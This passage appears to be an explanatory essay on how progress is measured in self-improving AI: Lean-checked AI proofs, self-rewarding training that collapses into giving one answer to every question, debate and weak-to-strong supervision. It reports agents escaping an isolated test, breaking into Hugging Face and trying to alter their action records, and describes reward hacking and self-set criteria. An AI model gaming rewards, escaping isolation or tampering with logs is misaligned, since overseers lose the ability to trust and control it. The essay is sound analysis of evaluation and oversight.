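| People fix a rule and a machine applies it | A won game, a checked proof | Results pass the rule more often, or on harder problems |
| People judge each result | An essay, a research direction | The judges prefer the newer results |
| The system sets its own tasks or rewards | A reward for agreeing with its own other answers | The system's score rises, for whatever reason |

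Many systems mix these arrangements. AlphaGo Zero supplied its own opponents, but the rules of Go decided who won. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that also revise the criteria they use to evaluate themselves. The paper warns that if those criteria differ from the real objective, the systems can improve in the wrong direction.

### A proof that nobody had to read

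On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

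The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The checks followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- **Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?** The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted its wording.
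- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent programs compared the theorem in the code with the one in Mathlib and found that they were the same.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, accepted it. So did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

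These checkers are far simpler than the AI that found the proof. They only have to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, without knowing why it was taken. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of them checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

A proof checker can itself have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI asked for a proof might exploit one instead. He hasn't seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. The Lean community responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes set theory, so it depends on axioms that people chose.

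On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted the shortest version. All three versions get the same result from a proof checker. The shortest is best if length matters most, but someone who wants to follow the argument might prefer the readable edition, which is about four times as long.

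Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof than to become certain that it is correct. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright. Torres cites a prediction in Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

### What a proof checker can't decide

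A proof checker can't detect whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept the proof.

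The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had already checked a formal statement of it. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October, is much harder to state. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the statement alone, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false, but the reasoning works only because mathematicians already believed the theorem.

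The formal proof may also differ from the written one. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 percent came with Lean code. A sign error later led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how an AI can turn a wrong argument into a valid proof. They wrote a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but deliberately used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra Ultra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The check confirmed that the theorem was true, but it did not test the argument they had submitted.

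They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One bound in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five. Bastounis and colleagues say that readers who want to learn from the paper's argument, or reuse part of it, can't rely on the Lean check, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

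A checker also cannot determine whether a theorem was worth proving. A program could print true sums such as 2 + 2 = 4 forever, and a checker would accept every one. An AI rewarded for the number of theorems it proved could show exponential progress without discovering anything. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as a great achievement because mathematicians have wanted one for more than 150 years. If AI starts choosing its own conjectures, someone has to decide which of them matter.

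Mathematicians already disagree about what makes a result good. In September, dozens of Claude agents produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians first proved in the 1990s. Buzzard compiled the code himself but says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. By contrast, Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, most values the consistency and reliability of mathematics, which formal proofs improve even when the theorem is old. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

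### When the judges are worse than the system

No rule can determine whether an essay, strategy or research proposal is good, so people have to judge each one. This works as long as the judges can recognise better work. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. In those situations, the experts' approval is a poor measure of further progress.

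Suppose expert reviewers predict correctly 60 percent of the time whether an idea will work. An AI makes the same kind of prediction, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If the reviewers' opinions serve as the answer key, the AI's score is the share of ideas on which it agrees with them:

| AI's true accuracy (percent) | Score when reviewers set the standard (percent) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 52 |
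| 70 | 54 |
| 80 | 56 |
| 90 | 58 |
| 100 | 60 |

Each 10-point gain in true accuracy adds only 2 points to the score. A perfect AI scores 60, while an AI that copies the reviewers scores 100. Progress would look slow even if it were fast, and training the AI to please the reviewers would make its predictions worse.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

If people can't judge the results, a model can supply its own rewards. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it gave the most common final answer and 0 if it didn't.

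At first, this worked about as well as training with true answers. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before on competition problems that were not in its training data. But when it trained on a set of about 17,000 difficult problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept bringing gradual gains. The collapse came at almost the same time as a sudden jump in the model's reward.

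The collapsed model wrote essentially random text and then gave the same final answer to nearly every problem. Because its answers all agreed, it earned close to the maximum reward. The 2026 paper *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports the same behaviour in a smaller model trained on science questions. One question asked how much sugar to dissolve in water. The model's reasoning reached the right amount, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned full reward.

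This reward can help before it does harm because a model's most common answer is often right. Suppose a model answers each of 60 questions correctly 70 percent of the time. On each of another 40, it is right 30 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer.

| Stage of training | Answers that match the most common one (percent) | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 54 |
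| Always gives its most common answer to each question | 100 | 60 |
| Gives one answer to every question | 100 | near 0 |

The reward rises by 30 points while accuracy rises by only 6. When accuracy then collapses, the reward stays at its maximum. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers didn't yet fully agree when the collapse began, so switching to a single answer raised the reward further. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, in general, this training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

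A company that tracked only the reward would therefore have mistaken the collapse for a breakthrough. The reward measured agreement, and the model was getting better at that. Shafayat and colleagues could detect the failure only because they had correct answers to other problems.

A model can also rate the quality of its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model score its own answers out of five, then trained it to prefer those it scored highly. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from about 10 to 15 to 20 percent, as judged by another AI model. The second gain was nearly as large as the first. But the answers became more than twice as long, and AI judges tend to favour long answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better answers.

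Researchers still disagree about when models can learn without correct answers supplied from outside. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that rewards based on majority votes can sometimes replace verified ones. It also notes that some reported gains may come from test problems already in the model's training data. Either explanation would be hard to confirm without a set of correct answers.

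### Checking a system against itself

Majority voting is a consistency check, and it can be very reliable if the votes are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula, by which the majority is almost certain to be right with enough votes if each vote is right more than half the time. The table applies it to questions with two possible answers:

| Number of votes | Majority is right if each vote is right 60 percent of the time | Majority is right if each vote is right 40 percent of the time |
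|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 5 | 68 percent | 32 percent |
| 101 | 98 percent | 2 percent |

Taking more votes from a judge makes the majority verdict more accurate if the judge is usually right, but less accurate if it is usually wrong. Votes from one model are also not independent, because they come from the same training and share the same misconceptions, so even a unanimous verdict may be a shared mistake.

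A stricter check can also leave a model with less to learn from. In the Knights and Knaves experiments, Qi and colleagues varied what share of the model's verdicts on a solution had to agree before they used that solution for training. Requiring more agreement made the judgements more accurate. But in the third round of training, the trained model's accuracy fell from 44.1 percent when 50 percent agreement was required to 42.5 percent at 60 and 40.4 percent at 70, possibly because the stricter rule discarded useful examples along with the doubtful ones.

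Shafayat and colleagues had more success with two other changes. In one, a fixed copy of the original model supplied all the majority answers, so the model being trained couldn't raise its reward by changing them. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. But the fixed copy never improves, so its mistakes stay in the answers.

In the other, they trained the model only on the one-third of problems where its answers agreed most often. Accuracy kept improving through three passes, reaching about the level achieved by training on the full set with true answers. This is the best evidence here that a model can improve for a while without outside answers. But the method requires problems easy enough that the model's majority answer is usually right, and the researchers again needed known answers to confirm that it had worked.

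Other methods monitor for signs that the correct answer is disappearing from the answers being voted on. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

### Weaker judges, debates and AI assistance

If an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much weaker judge could verify the proof, as long as the system broke it into steps the judge could check. In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed debate, a method meant to extend this to arguments too long for the judge to follow.

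Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the result after step 500,000. If their answers differ, the dispute began in the first half; otherwise, it began in the second. After about 20 such questions, only one step is left in dispute, and the judge can check it by hand. The method depends on at least one system exposing the other's mistake. It also helps less with questions whose answers may not depend on any single step, such as which research programme is more valuable.

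Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI models that had read a short story argued for different answers to a question about it, and judges who couldn't read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. When weaker AI models judged, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 percent. These are large gains, but people had written the questions and knew the answers, so the results don't show that debate would work equally well on questions nobody can answer.

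Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker model's judgements and hope that it learns the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With the best method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model but below its own full ability. The researchers again measured success with labels from people. A fixed judge may also become less useful as the model it judges improves, as it did in Song and colleagues' experiments.

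AI can also help people find errors that they can then confirm themselves. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page draft of Alessandro Masullo's proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

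Once an AI points to a particular error, a mathematician can often check it without studying the other 900 pages. If the AI reports no errors, the result is harder to judge, because the AI may have missed some or failed to report them. Chan and colleagues say that using AI to oversee other AI reliably is an unsolved problem, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

### Hidden tests, forecasts and practical effects

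A few correct answers from an outside source can be enough to detect when self-training is failing. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of their difficult problems, about 170, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop training. Stopping then kept nearly all of the model's best performance on every other test, because accuracy peaked at about the same time on all of them.

Such a test works only if the system can't train on it or access the answers, and capable agents may be difficult to keep out. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests and meant to keep them isolated. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to alter the records of their actions. Even a secure test needs questions whose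 answers people know, so it can't directly measure ability on questions people can't yet answer.

Forecasts avoid this limit because people can check them against what happens. If a system makes its prediction in advance, people can score it without understanding how the system reached it. One common score is the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating the probability it believes.

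The results of research ideas can provide such a test, and the reviewers in the earlier example could use them to discover that an AI predicts better than they do. But people still choose which events to ask about and what counts as success. A system that forecasts next month's experiments well may also be bad at forecasting the next decade's discoveries, and checking the longer forecasts takes ten years. If the system can influence events, it could improve its score by making its predictions come true.

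Practical effects are the most convincing evidence of progress in many fields. An engineer can measure whether a chip runs faster without understanding its design, just as Google DeepMind could time Gemini's training after AlphaEvolve's changes. Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive, so it makes sense to measure productivity directly. But faster chips and healthier patients count as progress because people want them. Side effects matter too, and they won't appear in the results if nobody thought to measure them.

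### Does an improving system need a human standard?

Human standards may seem the wrong way to judge a system that is better than people at everything. Evolution produced intelligence without anyone grading the results. Students surpass their teachers, and mathematicians have replaced older standards of proof with stricter ones. An advanced AI could likewise find mistakes in our standards and develop better ones. Its scores on our tests might then stop rising, or even fall, while it continued to improve.

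This is possible, but an outsider would have trouble distinguishing it from aimless change. Suppose successive versions of a system have these scores:

| Version | Proofs | Essays | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each new version is better than the previous one at two of the three tasks. If the system may choose after each round which tasks matter most, it can report three improvements in a row even though version 4 is identical to version 1. A score with fixed task weights could not rise three times and end where it started.

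Whether the system has improved still depends on how the tasks are weighted. If all three count equally, every version has a total of 6, so there is no progress. If proofs count double, the totals are 7, 8, 9 and 7, so the system improves twice and then loses everything it gained. The scores don't determine which weights are right. People can choose weights according to what they care about, but an AI that sets its own standard may choose different ones, and then the two may disagree about whether it is getting better.

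Two judges who value tasks differently can still agree that a new version is better if it improves on every task that either of them values. Some abilities, such as predicting events, winning contests and getting more done with the same compute, are also useful for almost any purpose. An outsider could therefore see that a system was becoming more powerful without sharing its idea of good work.

But knowing that one version is better than another isn't enough to measure diminishing returns. To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers have to compare versions at the same level of capability. If the system keeps changing what counts as capable, they can't say how many times its efficiency has doubled, and r has no definite value.
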